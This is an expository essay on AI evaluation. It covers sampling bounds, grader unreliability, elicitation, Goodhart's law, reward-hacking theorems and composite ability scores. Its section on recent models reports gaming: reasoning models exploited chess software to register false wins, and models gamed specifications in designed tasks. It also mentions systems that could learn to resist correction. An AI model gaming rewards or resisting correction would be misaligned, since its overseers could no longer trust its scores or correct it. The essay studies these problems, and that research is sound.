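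A theorem in Majumdar's paper limits how much a system's exposure to test tasks can distort its score. If the n tasks are a random sample, the expected gap between the system's score on them and its true average is at most √(2I/n), where I is the information the system has absorbed about the sample, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If it has absorbed nothing, the expected gap is zero. With 1,000 tasks and 5 nats of information, the expected gap is at most 10 percentage points. Memorising the answers to 1,000 four-choice questions takes up to 2,000 bits, or about 1,390 nats. The bound then exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. New questions avoid the problem if they don't closely resemble old ones.

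### Majumdar's theorem on finite evidence

Majumdar also claims that no finite record can settle whether a system is AGI for every possible task distribution. In Theorem 6.6, an evaluator sees n tasks drawn at random from an unknown distribution, with full transcripts of the system's work, and uses some rule to answer yes or no. The theorem states that for any n and any rule, there are two distributions such that:

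- the system is AGI under distribution 1 but not under distribution 2
- the chance of a correct yes under distribution 1, plus the chance of a correct no under distribution 2, is at most 1.

An evaluator who tossed a coin would also achieve a total of 1, so the theorem implies that the evidence can be worthless.

In Majumdar's proof, distribution 1 contains only tasks that the system passes. Distribution 2 is the same except that it gives weight ε to one task the system fails, where ε must be greater than δ, the allowed share of failures. A sample of n tasks from distribution 2 misses that task with probability (1 − ε)^n, and then looks just like a sample from distribution 1. Majumdar concludes that the total is at most 1, but the steps of the proof show only that it is at most 2 − (1 − ε)^n, which can be almost 2.

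For example, suppose the definition allows a 5% failure rate and the bad task has a weight of 6%. The evaluator sets 100 tasks and answers no if the system fails any of them. Under distribution 1, the evaluator is always correct. Under distribution 2, it misses the bad task with probability 0.94^100, or about 0.2%, so it is correct 99.8% of the time. The two probabilities of a correct answer add up to 1.998. The proof has another gap, because under distribution 1 it checks only breadth and none of Majumdar's other eight requirements.

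The weaker claim that no fixed number of tasks is enough for every distribution still holds, because the failure rate can always be closer to the limit. Suppose the limit is still 5%, and the system fails 4.9% of tasks under one distribution and 5.1% under another. In 1,000 tasks, the evaluator should expect 49 failures in one case and 51 in the other, but chance typically moves either number by about 7. A verdict based on the count would be right only slightly more often than a coin toss. Judging each case correctly 95% of the time would take about 130,000 tasks, and rates ten times closer to the limit would take a hundred times as many.

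Random sampling therefore can't provide an exact threshold match. Like the simulation procedure, it needs a margin around the limit, and it also has a small chance of error outside that margin.

Majumdar's original argument would work for a standard that allowed no failures. The bad task could then have a weight of one in a billion, and a test of 1,000 tasks would almost certainly not include it. His definition avoids this problem by requiring δ to be greater than zero.

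### Theories of capability

All of these calculations estimate an average success rate. Jo and Wilson argue that treating an average as a measure of capability already assumes a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators should state theirs. They discuss five theories, all developed for testing people:

- Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error. In practice, it averages the results and counts every question equally.
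- Item response theory estimates an underlying ability, θ. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones.
- Cognitive diagnostic models estimate separate skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for instance, takes both addition and subtraction. The models allow for careless slips and lucky guesses.
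- Bayesian network skill models also estimate separate skills, but they let mastery of one skill depend on mastery of others.
- Response-time models also consider how long an answer takes. Because an AI system's speed often depends on its hardware, Jo and Wilson suggest measuring the computation it uses instead.

Jo and Wilson applied the first four theories to seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models attempted eight kinds of task, such as finding rhymes, recommending films and recognising sarcasm, and received each question in 20 wordings.

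Average accuracy and the item-response estimate generally ranked the models in the same order, though the item-response method separated them more clearly and used fewer questions. But the same accuracy could correspond to different estimated abilities. One Qwen model was equally accurate at recognising sarcasm and at deciding whether words belonged to a category, but its estimated ability was higher on the category task because those questions were harder.

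The two skill-based theories differed more. In the cognitive diagnostic model, only a lack of social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, which accounted for part of the failure, so the tested models scored much higher on social reasoning. Both theories were applied to the same answers, and the difference came from the researchers' assumptions about which skills the task required.

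Wording also affected scores. A model's accuracy on the original questions differed from its average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. On a task about judging causes, two pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. In a smaller trial, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version showed differences of up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. All of these models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But the experiment shows why more questions in the same style can't solve the problem. They average out random errors but leave any bias that the style causes.

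Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators would record four things:

1. What a higher score is supposed to mean.
2. Whether the tasks depend on distinct skills, and if so which ones.
3. Which sources of variation, such as wording and model settings, they averaged over or held fixed.
4. Whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories.

One objection is that benchmarks are engineering tools, which only need to be quick and track progress roughly. Jo and Wilson accept this use but answer that it still relies on assumptions about which variation is noise, and that people often reuse the scores to make larger claims. Another objection is that predicting real-world results matters more than interpreting scores. Jo and Wilson agree that real-world performance is the final test, but think a stated theory makes it clearer what a score predicts.

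Their results support the card more strongly for some claims than for others. The rankings were similar whether they used the average or the item-response estimate, so an evaluator who only wants to rank models may lose little by using the average. The theory matters much more for claims that a model has or lacks a particular skill.

### Floors and ceilings

Tests can establish a floor, a level of capability that a system has, more easily than a ceiling, a level that it does not exceed. If a system solves many new and difficult problems, it can evidently solve problems of that kind. Failure may reflect a lack of ability, but it may also result from an unclear prompt, a missing tool or too little time. Evaluators call the work of removing such obstacles elicitation.

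A model that fails a test may pass if it is simply asked again. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) gave language models 21 attempts to produce a particular word, 20 of them with random variation. By the calculation in the table above, a model that fails all 20 varied attempts could still have a success rate of up to 14% per attempt. Given 20 more attempts, the models produced the right word in 11.2% of the English cases that had counted as failures and 4.5% of the Chinese ones.

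Larger budgets can make a greater difference. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave six models far more tokens than evaluators typically allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and half of the runs included feedback on whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
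|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points when they were not. As the budget grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving. A small fixed budget can therefore understate the capability of newer models more than that of older ones.

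The choice of scaffold can have a similar effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger difference for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. But when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three scaffolds on three newer open models, the scaffold mainly affected how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

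Researchers also disagree about whether scaffolds change how systems rank. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which the order of systems stayed stable, although their absolute scores became harder to predict. Hardy and colleagues found that the agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds varied from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. A result from one benchmark therefore doesn't show how much scaffolds affect rankings on another.

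Evaluators can still put an upper bound on a system's success rate with a stated scaffold and budget. If the system fails 1,000 independent tasks in a row, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. The calculation is the same as for a perfect score, with success and failure exchanged. But the bound no longer applies if someone finds a better scaffold. To claim that the system lacks the ability altogether, evaluators also need reasons to think that further elicitation wouldn't help.

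### The limits of graders

An answer key is enough to mark a multiple-choice question, but essays, medical advice and informal proofs need a grader, which is now often another language model. A grader that can't tell a sound proof from a subtly flawed one will give both the same mark. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models gave nearly 10 out of 10 to most attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems, so their marks barely separated good solutions from bad ones. Two other models used much more of the scale.

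*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that passing a test can show that a system draws every distinction the evaluator draws, but can never rule out that the system draws others as well. The proof assumes that the system always gives the same reply to the same input, that its replies depend only on differences it can detect, and that the evaluator tries every input.

Scores can also change with the grader while the answers stay the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two answers, then asked again with the order reversed. A small Qwen model changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, changed 14.7%.

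Asking the same grader several times improved accuracy only slightly. With one, three and five votes per pair, the small Qwen model's accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. The Qwen graders' errors had correlations of about 0.94 to 0.97. By the formula for related questions, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 give only slightly more information than one independent vote.

An overall score can stay nearly the same even when many individual results change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the identical comparison. The overall score moved by only about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, because changes in one model's favour largely cancelled changes in the other's. Changing GPT-4.1's instructions could also move the overall score. A version that asked for a verdict without reasoning and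 dropped several other instructions lowered it by 4.09 points.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) concludes from 14,882 gradings that replacing a grader can shift all the scores, change their order or make different answers indistinguishable. Adding a constant to the old scores corrects only for a shift. If the order has changed, evaluators have to grade the old answers again with the new grader.

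Other evidence suggests that regrading is more likely to change the order of two models with similar scores than of two with very different scores. *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about compilers, regraded 900 saved answers from nine models, using repeated runs, a different grader and changes to the grading instructions. The top three models kept their order in all six conditions, and among the rest, only models next to each other in the ranking swapped places.

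## What happens when the metric becomes a target

A system's score can differ from its capability even when nobody is trying to raise the score. The difference tends to grow once people choose systems by their scores or train them to score well.

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Critics later cited his remark against Margaret Thatcher's government, which based its monetary policy on targets for the money supply. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from a 1997 paper on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

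The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, in versions dating back to 1969. Under Campbell's law, pressure on a statistic also distorts whatever the statistic is supposed to monitor. He thought achievement tests could be valuable as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but not once the scores became the goal of teaching. An algebra teacher who drills a class on past exam problems can raise marks without improving mathematical ability much, and the drilling takes time away from the rest of algebra.

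### Capability plus error

Choosing systems by their scores causes trouble even if nobody teaches to the test. We can write each system's score as

score = capability + error

Suppose capability and error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. If a system scores m points above average, its expected capability is only m/2 above average, because error accounts for half of those m points on average. If the average is 50 and the best system scores 90, its capability is probably nearer 70.

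Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula that also covers errors related to capability. If capability has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is k, a score m above average implies an expected capability above average of

m × (a + k)/(a + b + 2k)

Covariance is positive if more capable systems tend to have larger errors in their favour, and negative if less capable systems do.

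| a | b | k | Expected capability per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

In the last row, a higher score implies a less capable system, because the error varies more than capability does and mostly favours weak systems. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that capability has the larger variance.

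High scores also become less informative about which system is better. With equal variances and no covariance, the correlation between score and capability is 0.71 across all systems, but about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers. As the cut-off rises, the correlation falls towards zero. A benchmark can therefore separate strong systems from weak ones fairly well but rank the leaders poorly. Expected capability still rises with the score, so it is still best to choose the highest scorer.

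### Strong, weak and benign forms

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this situation benign. They distinguish four outcomes as selection for high scores becomes more extreme:

- No Goodhart effect: the score stays correlated with capability, and expected capability approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation disappears, but expected capability still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: expected capability stays below some level short of the maximum, however high the score.
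- Strong: expected capability falls to its minimum.

Which of these happens depends partly on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, whereas wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

Suppose that capability is distributed like height, where extreme values are very rare, and that error is independent of capability and distributed like wealth, where extreme values are more common. An extremely high score then almost always comes from an extremely large error, and the system that achieved it is probably about average in capability. Selecting for even higher scores finds larger errors without improving capability, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law.

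The strong form can occur when the error also depends on capability. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, capability has a light-tailed distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error has a heavy tail, and weaker systems tend to have larger errors. If the smallest possible error is 1, the expected capability of systems that score above a large number m is approximately

1/m^(b − 1)

Here a larger b means the error has a lighter tail. Systems that score above 100 have an expected capability of about 1/10,000 when b is 3 and about 1/100,000,000 when b is 5. A lighter tail makes the outcome worse because extreme errors, though rarer, come from even weaker systems.

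An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which of these forms applies, because each score is only the sum of capability and error. The results concern scores without an upper limit, while most benchmarks report percentages. But even with percentages, an evaluator needs to know how many of the systems near 100% got there through error.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Developers also train systems towards a score. In reinforcement learning, they reward a system for certain results and adjust it to earn more reward. The reward is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. In one well-known failure, a system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course.

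Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe from such failures. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the true objective, and let P(π) be its total under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) and P(π) < P(π′)

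A proxy is unhackable if it never prefers the worse of two policies, though it may give both the same score. This is weaker than order match, which doesn't allow such ties.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it scores a robot that cleans only the attic higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen.

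The two-room proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean rooms with some probability. One policy cleans the attic half the time and nothing else, so its expected value is 0.5 under both the proxy and the true objective. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. Its true expected value is 1.4, but its expected proxy value is 0.4, so the proxy ranks it below the first policy.

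Theorem 1 generalises this result. If the set of policies contains an open set, any unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true objective does, unless the proxy or the objective gives every policy the same value. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy made by slightly adjusting its action probabilities.

The proof relies on linearity. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over every situation and action, of the reward for that action multiplied by how often the policy is expected to take it there. (Later occasions may count for less.) Skalse and colleagues call these frequencies visit counts. When we describe policies by their visit counts, the proxy and the true objective are like two sloping planes above the same floor. Unless the planes slope upwards in exactly the same direction, moving in some direction takes us up one and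 down the other. An open set has room for a small step that way, and the proxy ranks the policies at the start and end of that step in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when we consider only good policies, defined as those within any fixed distance of the best possible reward, because that set also contains an open set. The theorem applies to nearly deterministic policies for the same reason.

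*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, mainly for systems that plan with a world model, which predicts the effects of their actions. Even if the reward is correct, an inaccurate world model can make a worse policy look better. The argument about planes doesn't apply here because a policy's value is not linear in the model's predictions, so the paper instead uses the fact that this value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If the values under the world model and in the real environment ever rank two policies differently, some small change to some policy will raise one value and lower the other. Simulated test environments are also imperfect models, so training in one could improve simulated results while making real ones worse.

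### Finished models and models in training

With only finitely many policies, however, every true objective has a useful proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently (Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 2). Suppose the true objective ranks policy A above B and B above C. A proxy that ranks A first and gives B and C equal scores loses some information but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The proof finds such a proxy by gradually changing the reward until two policies are about to swap places and have equal scores.

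The original theorem had a small error in requiring only two policies with different visit counts. With exactly two policies, a proxy that gives them equal scores is uninformative, and any other proxy ranks them either correctly or in reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the theorem by requiring that the visit counts don't all lie on one straight line. Along a line, a linear score can only rise, fall or stay constant, so it can't give two different policies equal scores unless it gives all of them the same score.

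The corrected theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that any particular benchmark is one. The proxy that rewarded only a clean attic was hackable even though the robot had just eight policies. The guarantee also doesn't cover inaccurate world models, which can be impossible to make safe in this sense even when the set of policies is finite.

Comparing twenty finished models resembles the finite case. A benchmark might rank them correctly, perhaps with a few ties, and a flaw in it does no harm if none of the twenty exploits it. Training a model to score well on the benchmark is closer to the continuous case, because each step slightly changes a very large number of internal values, and training can keep any change that raises the score, whether or not it improves capability.

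The comparison is loose, however. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so training can reach only finitely many policies, though far too many to list. The theorems also assume a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A score for a whole essay or a long research project may not fit those assumptions.

A hackable proxy also won't necessarily cause reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition strict, arguably too strict, because it counts every wrongly ranked pair of policies, including pairs that training would never encounter. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so a reward that undervalues that discovery does little harm.

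As with computability, allowing a margin makes a positive result possible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* ignores a reversal unless both differences in value are larger than a tolerance ε. Suppose that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, that the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most δ, and that the system plans about H steps ahead. There is then no reversal larger than roughly

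H² × δ

If δ is 1 in 10,000, the limit is 0.01 out of a possible total reward of 10 for a system that plans 10 steps ahead, and 1 out of a possible 100 for a system that plans 100 steps ahead. The same inaccuracy matters more over longer tasks, even in proportion to the total reward.

### The case for limiting optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimise their systems. Their argument runs as follows:

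1. Training never produces a system that satisfies its objective perfectly. The model can't represent every possible function, the training data is only a sample of the real world, and the training process stops before it finds the best solution.
2. The objective is itself a proxy, because nobody can express everything a developer wants as a mathematical function.
3. Under strong optimisation, gaps of this kind can lead to the strong form of Goodhart's law.
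4. Nobody can find the breaking point in advance, since that would require knowing the tail of the gap, and the gap depends on a goal that nobody can write down.

They add that autonomous systems could learn to resist correction, which would make the damage irreversible. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's size so that it can't be optimised further.

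The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is weaker, because we can know that a gap exists without knowing how heavy its tail is. Two normal distributions give the benign form, even though the gap between score and capability can grow without limit. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only specific families of distributions, and describe the strong form as "a plausible default". They think, reasonably but without proof, that a favourable tail is unlikely because the gap can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out.

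In its mathematics, the paper treats the goal as a definite quantity with its own tail, but it also says that even one person rarely has a coherent function of this kind. Evaluators can avoid this difficulty with a stated capability by writing down the tasks and weights, but they still don't know the distribution of the error.

Developers might still notice the damage during training if they had another measure that training didn't affect, but they might not have much warning. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, while the proxy kept rising.

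### Evidence from recent models

Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them, so a flawed proxy was dangerous but not always harmful.

Language models find such flaws too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on eight kinds of task, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model could score highly by doing something the designers didn't intend. Every model did this at a non-negligible rate in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest. The tasks were designed to make exploitation possible, so the rates don't show how often it affects ordinary benchmarks. But they do show that the error can be larger for some models than others, which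 can change a ranking.

Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the software to register a win after inferring that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play. The error was largest where the models lacked the chess ability to win, much as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form. Someone who looked only at the number of wins could wrongly conclude that the models played excellent chess.

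### Hidden and renewed tests

One reply to Goodhart's law is that it doesn't apply to a metric used only for observation. If developers never train on a score or use it to choose between versions, development doesn't reward the system for exploiting the score's flaws. Campbell's defence of achievement tests relied on the same distinction.

It is hard to keep a metric accurate once people care about it. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, each of which would solve 80% of all tasks, and tests each version on a separate random sample of 1,000 tasks. By chance, the best version will probably score about 83%. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the model will look about three points better than it is, even though nobody trained on the test.

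A held-out test corrects this. Developers can't see its questions and don't use them for training or selection. The chosen version will score about 80% on this test on average, because the luck that helped it get chosen doesn't carry over. Hidden questions also reduce the risk of contamination. However, if the developer tries all 100 versions on the hidden test and again keeps the best, that test has become a target too. Evaluators can limit the number of attempts or replace the questions after each round.

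New questions don't remove errors that they share with the old ones. Suppose half of the variance in scores comes from capability, a quarter from luck with particular questions, and a quarter from how well a system suits the test's style and grader. If the three are independent and normally distributed, a system that scores 40 points above average gets about 20 of those points from capability, 10 from luck, and 10 from suiting the style and grader. On new questions with the same style and grader, it will score about 30 points above average. The drop shows the effect of luck, but the new score still overstates capability by about 10 points. Evaluators would have to change the style and grader as well to find the rest of the error.

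Developers can also repair a metric when they find a flaw. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars rewarded for their average speed, which could learn to block motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway moves faster. The paper's method trains a system on the flawed reward. People then compare the system's behaviour with that of a safer reference system. Where they disagree with the reward, the method mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour they dislike and leaves the rest alone. It then retrains the system and repeats the process.

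On a set of simulated tasks known for reward hacking, correcting the existing reward matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a new reward entirely from people's preferences, and it needed far fewer comparisons. Correcting the reward for a few kinds of event may be enough. Evaluators could similarly fix a benchmark each time they discover an exploit, but the repaired benchmark would still be a proxy, and a model trained further might learn to exploit another flaw.

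A flaw in a metric can be too rare for evaluators to notice and still dominate the results of optimisation. In a hypothetical game with no maximum score, versions of a system have an average capability of 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Each version's score equals its capability, except that one version in a million triggers a bug that adds 100 points. The correlation between score and capability is still above 0.9999, and an evaluator who tests 100 randomly chosen versions has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the bug.

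Suppose that a developer searches a billion random versions and keeps the one with the highest score. The best version that doesn't trigger the bug will score about 110. But around 1,000 versions will trigger it, and the highest scorer among them will reach about 182 with a capability of only 82. Although the metric was almost perfect for measuring capability, the developer will use it to choose this version over a far more capable one.

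## Combining many abilities into one number

Even if evaluators could measure every ability without error, and nobody trained systems to pass the tests, each system would still have a separate score for each ability. To decide which of two systems is more intelligent overall, evaluators have to combine each system's scores into one number, and how they combine them can change which system ranks higher.

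### A partial order

Suppose two imaginary systems, Hazel and Maple, are tested on mathematics, writing and memory. Hazel scores 90, 90 and 10, while Maple scores 60 on all three. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. Neither system dominates the other here, so their profiles alone don't determine which is better. Mathematicians call a ranking by dominance a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked.

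A single score can't leave two systems unranked, and it can't give equal scores to every pair in which neither system dominates the other. Suppose a third system, Willow, scores 95, 95 and 15. It dominates Hazel, but neither Willow nor Maple dominates the other. If Hazel ties with Maple and Maple ties with Willow, then Hazel ties with Willow, even though Willow is better at everything. Any score that ranks Willow above Hazel must therefore rank Maple above or below at least one of them, without any basis in their profiles.

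So no single metric can have an order match with the profiles themselves. Once evaluators state a rule for combining the abilities, capability becomes a single quantity, and an order match is possible again.

Combining scores also loses information. An average of 60 could come from Maple's three scores of 60 or from scores of 90, 80 and 10. Writing the scores side by side as one number would preserve them all, giving Hazel 090090010 and Maple 060060060, but it would rank systems by mathematics alone unless their mathematics scores tied.

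Unranked pairs of systems become more common as the list of abilities grows. If each of ten abilities were equally likely to favour either system, independently of the others, one system would be better at all ten in only 1 case out of 512. Real systems' abilities tend to improve together, so this happens more often in practice.

### Four kinds of average

The choice of tasks already involves a choice of weights. But people who agree on equal weights can still disagree about how far strength in one ability should make up for weakness in another. A family of averages called generalised means expresses this with an exponent, p:

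M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores.

| Exponent | Kind of average | Hazel (90, 90, 10) | Maple (60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 63.3 | 60 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 43.3 | 60 |
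| −1 | Harmonic mean | 24.5 | 60 |
| Towards −∞ | Lowest score | 10 | 60 |

Hazel leads on the arithmetic mean and trails on the others. The ranking of the two systems reverses when p is about 0.79. Under the arithmetic mean, ten extra points for writing make up for ten fewer points for memory. The geometric mean responds to proportions, so doubling Hazel's memory score from 10 to 20 would help as much as doubling any other score. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

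### The AGI Score

Psychologists have long measured human intelligence with batteries of varied tests, and several researchers have proposed doing the same for machines. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, compared batteries with single tasks such as making coffee or starting a successful business. A single task gives only a pass or a fail, while a battery can measure small improvements and include problems that the system's developers haven't seen. McPherson judged batteries better on all twelve criteria.

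Hendrycks and colleagues built their AGI Score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor called g at the top. The AGI Score gives each of ten broad abilities 10 points and divides them among narrower skills. Reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule.

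| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
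| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Choose the higher of two notes | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores date from October 2025, and developers have since released better models. Hendrycks and colleagues described the tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer system with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train models for the exact questions, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

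GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it would rank higher under any rule that raises the total whenever a score improves. The size of the gap between their totals depends on the rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. Taking the lowest ability score as the overall score, or at least using the geometric mean, would fit this comparison better than the arithmetic mean they use. They acknowledge that a system could have an AGI Score of 90% while scoring zero on memory storage, and that it would then have a kind of amnesia.

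### Penalties for uneven profiles

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, so strengths shouldn't fully cancel weaknesses. Choosing one exponent would be arbitrary, so the proposed measure calculates the generalised mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

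This is the area under the curve of M against p, divided by the width of the range. Maple gets 60, because its mean is 60 at every exponent, while Hazel gets about 43. Applied to the ten abilities, with a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57, the method gives these results:

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 7 | 24 |

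GPT-5's geometric mean is 16, even though its score of zero for memory storage should make the mean zero. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of the full score to keep the calculation from breaking down. Using one ten-thousandth instead would have given a geometric mean of about 25. The area is much less sensitive to this choice and would still be about 22 with a true zero.

The level at which evaluators apply the rule matters more. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing is a sum of scores for narrower skills, and the model scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. Fourati calculates that combining the narrower skills within each ability with a geometric mean would reduce the auditory score to nearly zero and the reasoning score from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if the reasoning skills had equal weights. If evaluators divide abilities finely enough, almost any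 system will score zero on at least one skill.

Fourati supports the figure of 24 with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's original puzzle set. GPT-5 solved about 10% to 18% of the puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles solved depends on how hard they are. The score on an easier set could have matched the arithmetic mean.

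It is also unclear which abilities are essential. A deaf person who scored 1 on auditory processing and 100 on nine other abilities would have a harmonic mean of about 9. Few people would accept that as a measure of the person's general intelligence. Fourati recommends reporting the arithmetic mean and the full curve alongside the area, and agrees that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

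### Central abilities and lasting ones

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, keeps the ten abilities but objects to weighting them equally and testing them only once. Reynolds treats intelligence as what philosophers of science call a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that some mechanism keeps together. A biological species is a standard example, since reproduction and shared ancestry keep its members' traits together. On this view, an ability should count for more if others depend on it, and evaluators should check whether the abilities persist.

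Reynolds proposes the following weight for ability i:

wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ

gᵢ reflects how closely ability i is related to the general factor in people, sᵢ is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on it, and each set of values adds up to 1. Evaluators would vary λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and report the range of scores.

One argument for unequal weights is that a system unable to retain anything new can hardly count as generally intelligent. Yet the paper's sample weights give memory storage only 7%, compared with 14% for reasoning and 13% for mathematics. They would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64, even though its worst failure was in memory storage. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative, but the example shows that weights based on human data may not penalise the failures that matter most in machines.

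The proposed tests of persistence have three parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

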